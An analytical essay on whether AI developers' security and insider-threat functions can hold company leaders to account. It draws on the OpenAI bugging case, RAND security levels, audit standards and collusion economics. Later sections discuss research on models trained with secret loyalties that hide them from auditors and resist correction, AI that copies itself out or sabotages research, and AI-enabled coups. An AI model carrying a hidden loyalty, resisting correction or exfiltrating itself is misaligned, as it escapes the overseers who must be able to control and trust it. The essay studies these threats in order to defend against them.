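# Independence of AI lab security functions from company leadership

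## What a frontier developer's security function does, and who commands it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Its security function consists of the teams that protect its systems, buildings, secrets and staff, including those that monitor and investigate employees. The function is independent of the company's leadership to the extent that it can apply its rules to everyone, including the chief executive, and no one it is investigating can stop the investigation.

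A security function's independence from company leadership depends on who hires and dismisses its head, sets its budget and gives it orders. It also depends on whether the security rules bind the company's leaders. A rule that no one may copy a model without a colleague's consent does little if a founder can get it waived with a phone call.

Banks, defence contractors and intelligence agencies have faced both questions for decades. An AI developer differs from them in its main asset, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without the months of computing needed to train it. The training code also needs guarding, as do research secrets, because a rival who knows which methods worked can skip the ones that didn't. Tampering is a danger as well as theft, since an engineer who can write to the weights or the training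 code can change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it.

### The parts of the function

Computer security staff decide who can access which systems. Where they have their own head, that person is the chief information security officer (CISO). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices gives a fair picture of the baseline. It draws on publications by the industry body's member companies and on talks with their experts. Under least privilege, each person gets only the access their job requires. Separation of duties splits a consequential task among several people or teams so that nobody can complete it alone. For critical operations, the brief recommends quorum-based access, or two-person approval, which requires two or more administrators to act together. It also recommends encrypting stored weights and logging user activity.

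Separation of duties, read literally, constrains a chief executive as much as a junior engineer. But the brief doesn't cover who may instruct or dismiss the administrators, and their approval is a weak check if they can't safely refuse a request.

Corporate security protects a company's people and places. OpenAI's job advertisement *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* describes a team that protects all employees and executives, and its *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* makes the same team responsible for the company's data centres. OpenAI has also advertised for "executive protection" staff to plan its leaders' travel, events and daily movements. The company has reason to protect them. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then making threats at the company's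 headquarters, according to AP's *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026). But guards who plan a chief executive's day know where he goes and whom he meets, and the advertisement asks for discretion. One branch of the security function therefore personally serves people whom another branch might someday have to investigate.

Vetting starts with applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had already been targeted by people seeking jobs under false identities and expected more of them. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, so a clean record at hiring does little to rule out later risk. Government work brings further requirements, and the Washington-based role at OpenAI includes overseeing the personnel security programmes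 that the government requires.

The security function also watches people who have already passed the checks. An insider-threat programme works to prevent, detect and investigate harm done by insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or secrets. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes three kinds of tools that OpenAI expects its investigators to master, which pool security logs from across the company, detect sensitive data on its way out, and flag sudden changes in a person's behaviour. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator*, a job advertisement, covers long-running investigations of threats from employees as well as outsiders. By Huxiu's account, the evidence may come from logs, device forensics, access records or interviews. An investigator with that access can reconstruct much of a colleague's working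 week. Huxiu also reports that the investigator works with the personnel, legal and IT departments.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had to use most of these powers at once. On 30 September its staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. OpenAI worked out that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. According to the Justice Department, the company's leaders regularly used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments.

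The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the offices showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near it about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on 5 October, according to the FBI, it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a bag he had left in a different room, containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. The complaint also cites questions he had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives, and prompts about building a continuous recorder from a chatbot account linked to his wife.

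FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI dismissed him. According to a company spokesperson in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and trace it to him, and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

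Whether this was espionage is much less clear. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and Judge Alex Tse at first held him without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, which would fit an engineer looking for his next job about as well as it fits an agent. The travel plans are harder to explain away. Prosecutors claimed that the Saudi government had booked him and his family one-way flights to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. They later also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox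 and photographed confidential ones, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

On 24 November, however, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. Alfozan is presumed innocent of the narrower charge.

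Even if only that charge is true, an employee who had been at the company for little more than a year got a recorder into the room where its leaders talk, and it stayed there for about two days. That would be enough to support the researchers in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) who want tighter controls on what employees can access. An AI engineer had faced a similar accusation before. In March 2024, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer, alleging that the engineer had moved AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies.

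A side effect of OpenAI's remedy is that a camera in the executive conference room records the executives themselves. Someone has to decide how long to keep the footage, who may watch it, and whether an executive can have the camera switched off.

### Recruits from the FBI and the CIA

The developers had begun hiring counterintelligence specialists before the recorder was found. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, is on the national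 security advisory council that Anthropic set up in 2025.

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. Huxiu gives matching figures for Anthropic from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, and reports an increase at OpenAI from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Huxiu's wording could cover advertised openings as well as people hired, and both companies were growing fast, so the counts are better evidence of a new kind of job than of a shift in priorities. The job advertisements show the change more clearly. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. The recent senior post calls for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and pays a base salary of $230,400 to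 $500,000.

### Boards, chief executives and the head of security

Ordinary company governance determines who can give the security staff orders. The chief executive runs the company day to day and appoints the other executives. The board of directors, which the shareholders normally elect, sits above the chief executive. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets their pay and approves the company's largest decisions. A full board is too large and meets too rarely to follow every subject closely, so it delegates some subjects, typically including the checking of the accounts, to committees of a few directors each.

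Authority thus runs from shareholders to the board to the chief executive to everyone else. Information has to travel up the same chain, so directors learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they are meant to supervise. A head of security normally ranks somewhere below the chief executive. The reporting line, meaning whom an officer formally answers to, determines who can instruct, reward and dismiss that officer. If the line ends at the chief executive, a finding against the chief executive goes first to the person it concerns.

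Having the security function report to the board instead helps only to the extent that the board is independent of management, and at a founder-led company the two overlap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a complicated example. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power in elections for the other directors and in most other shareholder votes.

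A head of security at Anthropic who reported to the board would report to a body that the president chairs and the chief executive sits on, but whose majority the trustees can replace. How much independence that majority provides is disputed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely. He adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

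At OpenAI, "the head of security" may not be one person. When Dane Stuckey arrived as CISO in 2024, he said he would work alongside Matt Knight, the head of security, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Mahairas took over corporate security the following year. AsiaOne reports that in 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of a drive to secure the company's internal systems. The same article includes staff complaints that management had put speed before security. In August Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to the work. Few security chiefs could move that many engineers on their own authority, which is an argument for leaving security under the people who run the company. The weakness is that such an executive can also call the engineers back when a product is late.

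Meta offers a small example of a security rule that applies to senior executives. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other staff, and according to the *Financial Times*, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. A harder test would be whether Mark Zuckerberg needs approval too, and what would happen to the person who refused him.

### Five trusted people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 engineers can change a developer's best model, and that a foreign intelligence service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recruiting each of them this year. Its chance of recruiting at least one is then about 39 per cent. If only five trusted people can change the model, the chance drops to half of one per cent. If any change also needs two of the five to agree, the service must recruit two of them, and its chance drops to about one in 100,000. Real recruitment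 odds are unknown, but limiting access to fewer people and requiring a second person's approval both reduce the service's chance of success, whatever the starting figure.

The last step assumes that the five are independent of one another, so that recruiting one doesn't make it easier to recruit the next. That assumption is tolerable when the threat is a foreign intelligence service, but it fails when the threat is their own chief executive, because all five may owe their jobs to that person. A chief executive who can dismiss any of them and name the successor doesn't need to corrupt two people in secret, and can instead ask for their approval and replace anyone who refuses. The change would still carry two signatures, but the chief executive would effectively have made the decision alone.

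A second drawback of the short list is that only five people could notice an odd change to the code, down from 500. An arrangement meant to keep out spies would also help a company leader who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

Restoring access to the other 495 would also bring back the 39 per cent. The five can keep their access, but the company then depends on them and on whoever can dismiss them. If only the chief executive can do so, the controls stop everyone except the chief executive, and if nobody can, five employees control the model without being accountable to anyone.

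## Who counts as an insider threat

By the usual definitions, a chief executive who can pressure five trusted engineers is as much an insider as they are. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) study insider cases at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected more than 3,000. The definition in their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* covers current and former insiders, and both accidental and deliberate harm to the organisation. It does not depend on rank. The US government's definition, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes before extending it to AI models, does not depend on rank either. It covers any insider who may use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

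The definitions differ on who the victim must be, which matters when the insider is a leader. An engineer who sells the weights clearly harms the company, but a founder who trains the company's model to favour him may harm users or the public without hurting the company commercially. If a programme covers only harm to the company, and the leaders decide what the company's interests are, it will miss all but fairly crude misconduct by those leaders.

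Still, neither definition lets the chief executive off. The exemption mostly comes from the procedure.

### From the asset list to the decision

An insider-threat programme should detect when a copy of a developer's best model is put on a server where it shouldn't be. This applies whether a research engineer put it there or the chief executive told a systems administrator to do it without giving a reason.

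In the US government, the head of each agency sets up its insider threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's handbook for federal agencies, the *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), starts with designating a senior official, then covers training, monitoring and analysis. The executive order behind these programmes, published by ODNI (2011), applies to all users of classified networks, but it leaves the head of each agency to designate the official in charge. At the Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, the Secretary appoints that official and a committee of senior leaders oversees the programme.

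The people running the programme then list what it has to protect. Gardner and colleagues suggest asking the business owner of each asset who has access to it and how that access is granted and revoked. They warn that people tend to rate whatever they control as the most critical asset, and that making the list needs leadership's backing because it takes time and money. Anyone making this list at an AI developer will include the model weights. But they may leave out a version of the model without safeguards, or the training data that shapes how the model treats particular people, unless someone senior accepts that the company's own leaders could misuse them.

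The programme begins to treat the two acts differently when it assesses access, although they are physically identical. The engineer needed permission to copy the model and didn't have it, so the copy broke a rule. The chief executive authorised their own copy.

The warning signs of an insider threat are also harder to apply to a chief executive than to other employees. Gardner and colleagues list repeated policy violations, disruptive behaviour, poor performance, and money troubles or sudden unexplained wealth. Managers report these signs to the personnel department, which can pass a watch list to the investigators. If someone with access to trade secrets resigns, the investigators look closely at the 30 days before and after the resignation. This process relies on managers reporting on their staff, and a chief executive has no manager. Software that looks for unusual activity is similarly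 hard to apply. In one case from the guide, a research chemist had downloaded 15 times as much as the next-heaviest user, and the material had nothing to do with his research. A chief executive's activity can't be compared with that of anyone else in the same job, and almost everything in the company relates to the chief executive's work.

A small team sorts the alerts, and Gardner and colleagues give thorough advice on keeping investigations secret. Investigators who want one accountant's login records should request those of the whole accounting department and another team, so that nobody can guess the target. They should also encrypt their email and plan for the possibility that the suspect can listen in on their online meetings. But Gardner and colleagues also say a programme should consider involving top executives, and they place an executive council or steering committee above it.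 An investigation is much harder to hide from a suspect who is entitled to a briefing.

The team then refers the case for a decision. The guide calls for a documented chain of escalation and a clear statement of who has the final say. In the chemist's case, Gardner and colleagues think a team could have gone to senior management and the personnel department, and either dismissed him at once or watched him more closely. If the suspect is the chief executive, the team would be referring the case to the suspect or to people the suspect can dismiss.

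Their advice on the reporting line makes this worse. They found that programmes run into the fewest complications when they report straight to the head of the organisation or a principal deputy. They list nine other arrangements they have seen, such as reporting to the chief risk officer or the ethics office, but none in which the programme reports to the board. They have good reasons for their advice, since a programme under the chief executive gets cooperation and data from the other executives, whereas one inside the IT department tends to focus on IT tools. Reporting to the chief executive is probably the best arrangement for catching the engineer. But their case collection can't show how it performs against the chief executive, because it contains only people whom a court convicted or found liable, and so leaves out any leader who shut down an inquiry before it got that far.

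Gardner and colleagues warn that members of an insider threat programme may use it to accuse people falsely or to cover for colleagues, and they recommend assessments by outsiders. They also advise random audits of different data sources, partly to disguise real inquiries. If the random sample includes leaders' records, these audits could reach a leader without anyone having to accuse the leader first.

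Under US rules for defence contractors, management also chooses the person who watches for insider threats, but is itself subject to government checks. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, part of the federal code that governs companies holding classified information, the contractor's senior management official appoints the person who runs the insider-threat programme, who may also be the company's security officer. The government must find the senior official eligible for access to classified information. Majority owners, and anyone else with the power to influence the company's management, must either obtain the same clearance, if the government requires it, or accept formal exclusion. To exclude an owner, the governing board must affirm that the person will not have classified information and is in no position to damage the company's handling of classified contracts.

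Under the rule, owning a company does not by itself give someone access to its secrets. But the rule applies only to classified information, so it does not cover a developer's model weights unless the government classifies them.

### Attackers ranked by skill

Most of the vocabulary of AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand. *Security*, a talk on data-centre security hosted by the research group FAR.AI, summarises SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates or insider threats, and SL5 as protection against a state that has made the company its priority target.

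Insiders therefore appear as one level on a scale of attacker capability. That scale suits attackers who have to break in, but a chief executive with almost no hacking skill could simply order a copy of the weights. In principle, a company could withstand the best foreign intelligence service and still hand everything to its founder on request. But if engineers build the hardware so that weights cannot leave it, whoever asks, a measure against foreign spies will also stop the founder. Whether a high security level binds the leadership depends on how the company reaches it, and in particular on whether its controls have a setting that an executive can order someone to change.

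Later work still treats states as the main adversary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The standard aims to prevent tampering with models as well as keep them secret, and it sorts staff into five tiers with graduated vetting. The company sets the capability thresholds that determine which models need SL5 protection, so its leaders have a say over what the strictest rules cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's goal as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states, which makes the insider someone a state has recruited or planted.

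Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* also extends the term to AI. This is sensible, because an AI agent with login credentials is in much the same position as a contractor. But if the term can cover software, it can more easily cover the people who run the company, since they already fit the original definition.

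The harder cases involve secrets that aren't files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how that make models better, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. A rival can pick up some insights from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Senior leaders hear about methods from every team, and much of their job is talking to investors, ministers and other companies. A researcher who explains a training method over dinner has leaked it, but a chief executive who does the same may have been negotiating a partnership. Security staff can't tell whether it was a leak unless someone has written down what the chief executive is free to disclose.

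### Management override

Financial auditing standards treat management override, an executive's use of authority to get round a control that binds everyone else, as a risk in every company. Both ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, and AS 2401, its American counterpart from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, take this position. The reasoning is that managers can tell subordinates to make false entries, and that controls which work on subordinates give little protection against the people who direct them. Auditors therefore test a company's accounting entries, look for bias in its estimates and ask what business purpose its unusual transactions served. They do this at every company, whether or not they have reason to doubt the managers, so no executive has to take it as an accusation.

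At an AI developer, this practice would mean that someone checks a sample of the leaders' own access and orders every year, without waiting for an alert.

The best-known figures on insider fraud give this approach some support. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

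| Position of the perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

If every case had cost the median for its group, owners and executives would account for about half the losses but only a sixth of the cases. The actual share may differ, because a few enormous frauds dominate the true totals, but a programme that monitored only employees would clearly miss a good deal of the loss.

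Part of the difference in losses arises because executives handle larger sums, and it would exist even if controls bound everyone equally. The figures also don't show that override is particular to executives. When ACFE asked which weakness in a company's controls had contributed most, investigators named override in about a fifth of cases at every level, including employees. Executives' cases stood out for a "poor tone at the top", which was the main weakness in 20 per cent of them, against 7 per cent overall. The share of 16 per cent is probably too low, because it counts only frauds that were found and investigated, and executives are best placed to keep a fraud from being found or investigated.

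Some of the other findings bear on how a developer might protect its weights. Of the perpetrators, 88 per cent had no known fraud charge or conviction, so background checks would have stopped few of them. Nearly half the cases involved two or more people acting together, which is a concern for any developer that relies on two-person approval. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The insider-threat programme is therefore watching the people most likely to notice a leader's misconduct.

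Stolen money eventually leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a copied model is still on the company's servers, working as before. If an executive's fraud takes 23 months to discover even with auditors looking for the missing money, there is little reason to expect a copied or altered model to be discovered sooner.

### Leaders and secret loyalties

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They name the leaders of AI developers among those most likely to try, alongside heads of state and military officials.

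Their argument starts from the fact that a coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that do the same work could remove that check, both in the military and inside the company that builds them. In one of their scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. Nobody is plotting anything yet, but the AI system will do things the engineers might have refused to do.

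A chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Those models would help to build their successors and could pass the loyalty on, until systems that carry it were running in government offices and the armed forces. Forethought describes this danger and a second one, exclusive access. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to let fewer people use them. But a chief executive may be able to demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal risk, and would then have planning and hacking abilities that nobody else could match. Access to models without safeguards matters most, because they will help with requests that the public version refuses. Forethought concludes that security measures must "be robust to even the most senior insiders."

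Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose, but they note that some, such as terms in a government contract, take two parties to change. They also think that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so a modest obstacle could prevent most attempts. This is a plausible guess about leaders' character.

How soon any of this could happen depends on how much of the developers' research AI can do. In April 2025, Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model undetected would be very difficult because of the technical work involved. That October, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argued that a loyalty planted in Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus would gain its owner nothing, since the model wasn't capable enough to do much with it. Both arguments are weaker now, because models have since taken on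 a growing share of that research.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, expects a serious risk within a few years and worries most about company leaders and states. He writes that senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems and the versions of models without safeguards, can bypass monitoring, and will be among the last people automation replaces. He thinks a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if it takes hold as intended, the model hides it, and the model is both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these models evade auditors who see only their inputs and outputs. It also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically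 consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows a model favouring one person, but it is weaker evidence that anyone planted a loyalty, because the behaviour may not have been planned.

An attacker also has to make the model's loyalty last. If a training run takes a year and the attacker intervenes in month nine, the remaining three months of ordinary training may remove it. Banerjee infers that the attacker must also teach the model to resist correction, and that a human would probably need an automated AI researcher to do all this.

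An insider who uses an AI system doing research to carry out an attack has to instruct it in something close to plain language, so the company can look for the instruction in its records of what people ask its AI systems. An insider who is caught loses their job and can be kept out of every other developer. Both defences are good against a rogue human researcher, but against a chief executive they depend on reviewers being allowed to read the chief executive's conversations with the AI systems and on somebody having the power to dismiss the chief executive.

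Two of Banerjee's other defences are more reliable because outsiders can operate them. He identifies roughly 25 people and offices, including company chief executives, to whom a model's loyalty would be most worrying. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each by name. A government could also have models from rival companies check one another's work, since one conspirator is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But that check requires rivals of similar strength, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead.

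### Whether a leader can be an intruder

None of this will persuade someone who thinks the whole category is confused. They would argue that an intruder acts without authority, whereas the board has given the chief executive the authority to decide who may copy the model, who trains it and how it behaves. If the chief executive orders a copy, that order is the authorisation. On this view, a security officer who blocks the copy is disobeying the company, not protecting it from an insider. Worse, the officer is substituting one employee's judgement for that of the person whom the directors chose and can remove.

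The objection is right that security staff should not veto decisions merely because they dislike them, but it leaves out the limits that the law, the company's charter and the board place on a chief executive's authority. Anyone who exceeds those limits is acting without authorisation, whatever their rank. A chief executive who falsifies the accounts commits fraud, even if they have the password and the finance department follows their orders. Under the defence contractors' rule, a majority owner can be entitled to choose the directors and still have no right to open a classified file.

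That reply depends on the limits, and there may be none on the acts that matter most at an AI developer. Forethought notes that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so it wants separate rules against doing so. A board won't have forbidden such acts if it has never considered them. A charter helps only if the people it restrains can't rewrite it, and at Anthropic the co-founders' company holds a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

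Security staff can get around the gap when the threat is a secret loyalty. On Banerjee's definition, such a loyalty is concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer, and the developer is the whole company, including its directors, rather than its chief executive. A chief executive may well be entitled to decide that the model should recommend the company's own products, but hiding that decision prevents the directors from overruling it and customers from going elsewhere because of it. Security staff can therefore check whether the people entitled to know about a change to the model did know, which is a question of fact, without having to guess at the chief executive's motives.

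Concealment is a less useful test when the chief executive has had the model weights copied to the wrong server, because the executive may have had a good reason and no general duty to explain it to a systems administrator. If the board has ruled that nobody may move the weights without its consent, the administrator can ask for that consent and treat an order without it as she would treat one from an engineer. If the board has made no such rule, she has only a suspicion to weigh against her employer's instruction.

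## Appointing, paying and dismissing the head of security

The administrator could take her suspicion to the head of security, who has more standing and can open an investigation. But a company leader can also control the head of security, through appointment, pay and shares, budget, staff, written mandate, access to information, and dismissal. A company can divide these powers among different people or bodies. A head of security may therefore be protected from dismissal but have no budget, or be well funded but have no right to open the chief executive's records.

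### The levers of control

A leader who appoints a compliant head of security may never need to use pay or dismissal to control them. Appointing a loyal former colleague, or someone known for not making trouble, breaks no rule and leaves no evidence for an auditor to find. If the board makes the appointment, the head owes the job to the directors, although management may still draw up the shortlist. Steve Martano of the recruitment firm Artico Search told Martin Hinton for *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (2026) that deputy CISOs at the largest companies rarely get the top job, because companies use a departure to bring in a fresh perspective. Hiring an outsider avoids old friendships with executives, but it also leaves the new head without colleagues she knows well enough to tell her informally what is going on.

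Pay can gradually weaken the head of security's independence. If her bonus depends on release dates, every security review that delays a product costs her money. Shares give her a longer-term reason to keep the company's leader happy, because employees typically earn them over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave. Having a committee of directors set her pay, mostly as fixed salary, would remove both pressures. But she would then gain little when the company did well, and might become slower to approve anything.

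Moving the security budget away from management can make money and staff harder to find. Most chief information security officers (CISOs) work under the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) notes that IT departments are used to large budgets and have the staff to manage projects. A CISO who leaves IT to report directly to the chief executive has to find those resources elsewhere. The usual argument for leaving is that the CIO has reasons to spend less on security. In CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), Zach Lewis, the CISO of a health-sciences university, imagines a CIO who refuses a repair because the downtime would hurt the CIO's bonus. Flavio Villanustre, a CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, replies that putting security under the lawyers or the finance chief could damage its cooperation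 with IT, and that forcing such moves could backfire. A board-approved minimum budget would protect security from underfunding, but few directors know what the minimum should be.

A leader can also obstruct an inquiry by removing investigators instead of the head of security. Reassigning the two investigators who understand the training systems may end an inquiry as surely as dismissing their boss, and it looks like ordinary management. If only the head of security can reassign or dismiss her investigators, the leader has to ask her to do it, so she at least learns that the leader wants them removed.

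The written mandate determines whose conduct the head of security may examine and which systems she is responsible for. A chief executive who can rewrite the mandate can exclude himself from it, unless changes need a board vote. Mandates can also leave unintended gaps. Hinton reports a survey in which the CISO held primary responsibility for AI governance at 26 per cent of companies with under $1 billion in revenue, but at only 7 per cent of those with $10 billion or more. Only 73 security chiefs answered for the largest companies, so 7 per cent is about five people. A head of security whose mandate leaves out AI governance might control who copies a model but have no say over how anyone trains it, and training is where a leader would plant a secret loyalty.

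The head of security needs to receive information and be able to pass it to someone above her. If she has to request access logs from a team that answers to the chief executive, she sees only what that team sends. Sending the logs straight to her department would mean that a leader who wanted to hide something had to tamper with them or order someone else to. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CSO Online that a CIO can filter or reshape a security chief's warnings to suit a delivery schedule, even without bad faith, because the two have different jobs. If the head of security met regularly with the directors without executives present, her warnings would reach them unfiltered.

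A company leader who has the power to dismiss the head of security can also get the head's pay, mandate or staffing changed just by asking. If the board holds that power instead, the leader must justify a dismissal to people who can question the reasons.

Some practitioners think these formal arrangements matter less than the security chief's personal standing. Aaron Painter, who runs the security vendor Nametag, told CSO Online that organisation charts matter far less than whether executives bring the CISO in early and listen. He is probably right about most security work, in which the leader and the security chief want the same thing. But a leader can withdraw the influence they have given the security chief, and has a reason to do so when under suspicion.

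### Tirole's supervisor

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) analyses a similar problem. A principal wants work done but cannot see how well the agent does it, so the principal hires a supervisor who can. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults, while the factory owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer earns the same wage whatever the report, the engineer has no reason to lie, so the owner learns everything the engineer knows by paying only that wage.

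The arrangement fails once the worker and the engineer can exchange favours that the owner cannot see. The owner wants to pay the worker less when the engineer finds more faults, so the worker gains if the engineer underreports them and can share that gain with the engineer. In the simplest version of the model, the engineer always understates the faults, and the owner gains nothing by employing one. The owner does better if the quality of the parts affects some visible result, because the engineer's pay can be tied to it.

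In Tirole's terms, an AI developer's directors are the principal, the chief executive is the agent and the head of security is the supervisor. The usual arrangement looks worse than the one in Tirole's factory, because the worker there has to reward the engineer secretly, whereas a chief executive can reward the head of security openly at the annual pay review. Tirole's first remedy, a fixed wage from the principal, is possible only if the board sets the head of security's pay. His second, tying pay to results, is weaker here because a model may be secretly copied or altered without any result the directors can see.

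Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and suggests this is a reason organisations use consultants and move civil servants around. That favours giving a head of security a fixed term of a few years. The term would have to be non-renewable, because otherwise she would have an incentive to spend its last year pleasing whoever decides on renewal.

A head of security can also collude with the chief executive by not monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This is safer for both of them than suppressing a finding, because a head of security who never opened the chief executive's logs has no finding to suppress and can later say truthfully that she knew nothing. Protecting her right to report does not help much in that case,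 so the board would have to require her to monitor.

Economists disagree about how much discretion a supervisor should have. Tirole expects organisations to respond to collusion with impersonal rules that leave middle managers little discretion. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and the workers below. At an AI developer, following Tirole's approach might mean using software that sends the directors every alert about an executive's account, while the 2011 paper's approach would let the head of security suspend the account herself. Suspending the account is faster and harder to ignore than sending an alert, but it relies more on her honesty.

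### When silence pays

Suppose the head of security discovers that the chief executive has copied a model in breach of the board's rules. She can report it to the directors or keep quiet. If she cares only about money, she reports when

chance of dismissal × value of the job < chance of discovery × penalty for silence.

All the figures in this example are invented except the cited salary. The job is worth $6 million to the head of security, counting future pay and shares. That is about 17 times the $350,000 average salary that *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives for a deputy CISO at companies with at least $10 billion in revenue, so it would have to consist largely of shares. If the chief executive can dismiss her, she has an 80 per cent chance of losing the job by reporting, an expected loss of $4.8 million. If she keeps quiet, there is a 10 per cent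 chance that someone finds out and she suffers a $10 million penalty, an expected loss of $1 million, so she is better off financially keeping quiet.

If dismissal instead requires the board's consent, and this cuts the chance of dismissal to 10 per cent, reporting costs her $0.6 million in expectation. Silence still costs $1 million, so she reports, even though nobody has become more honest.

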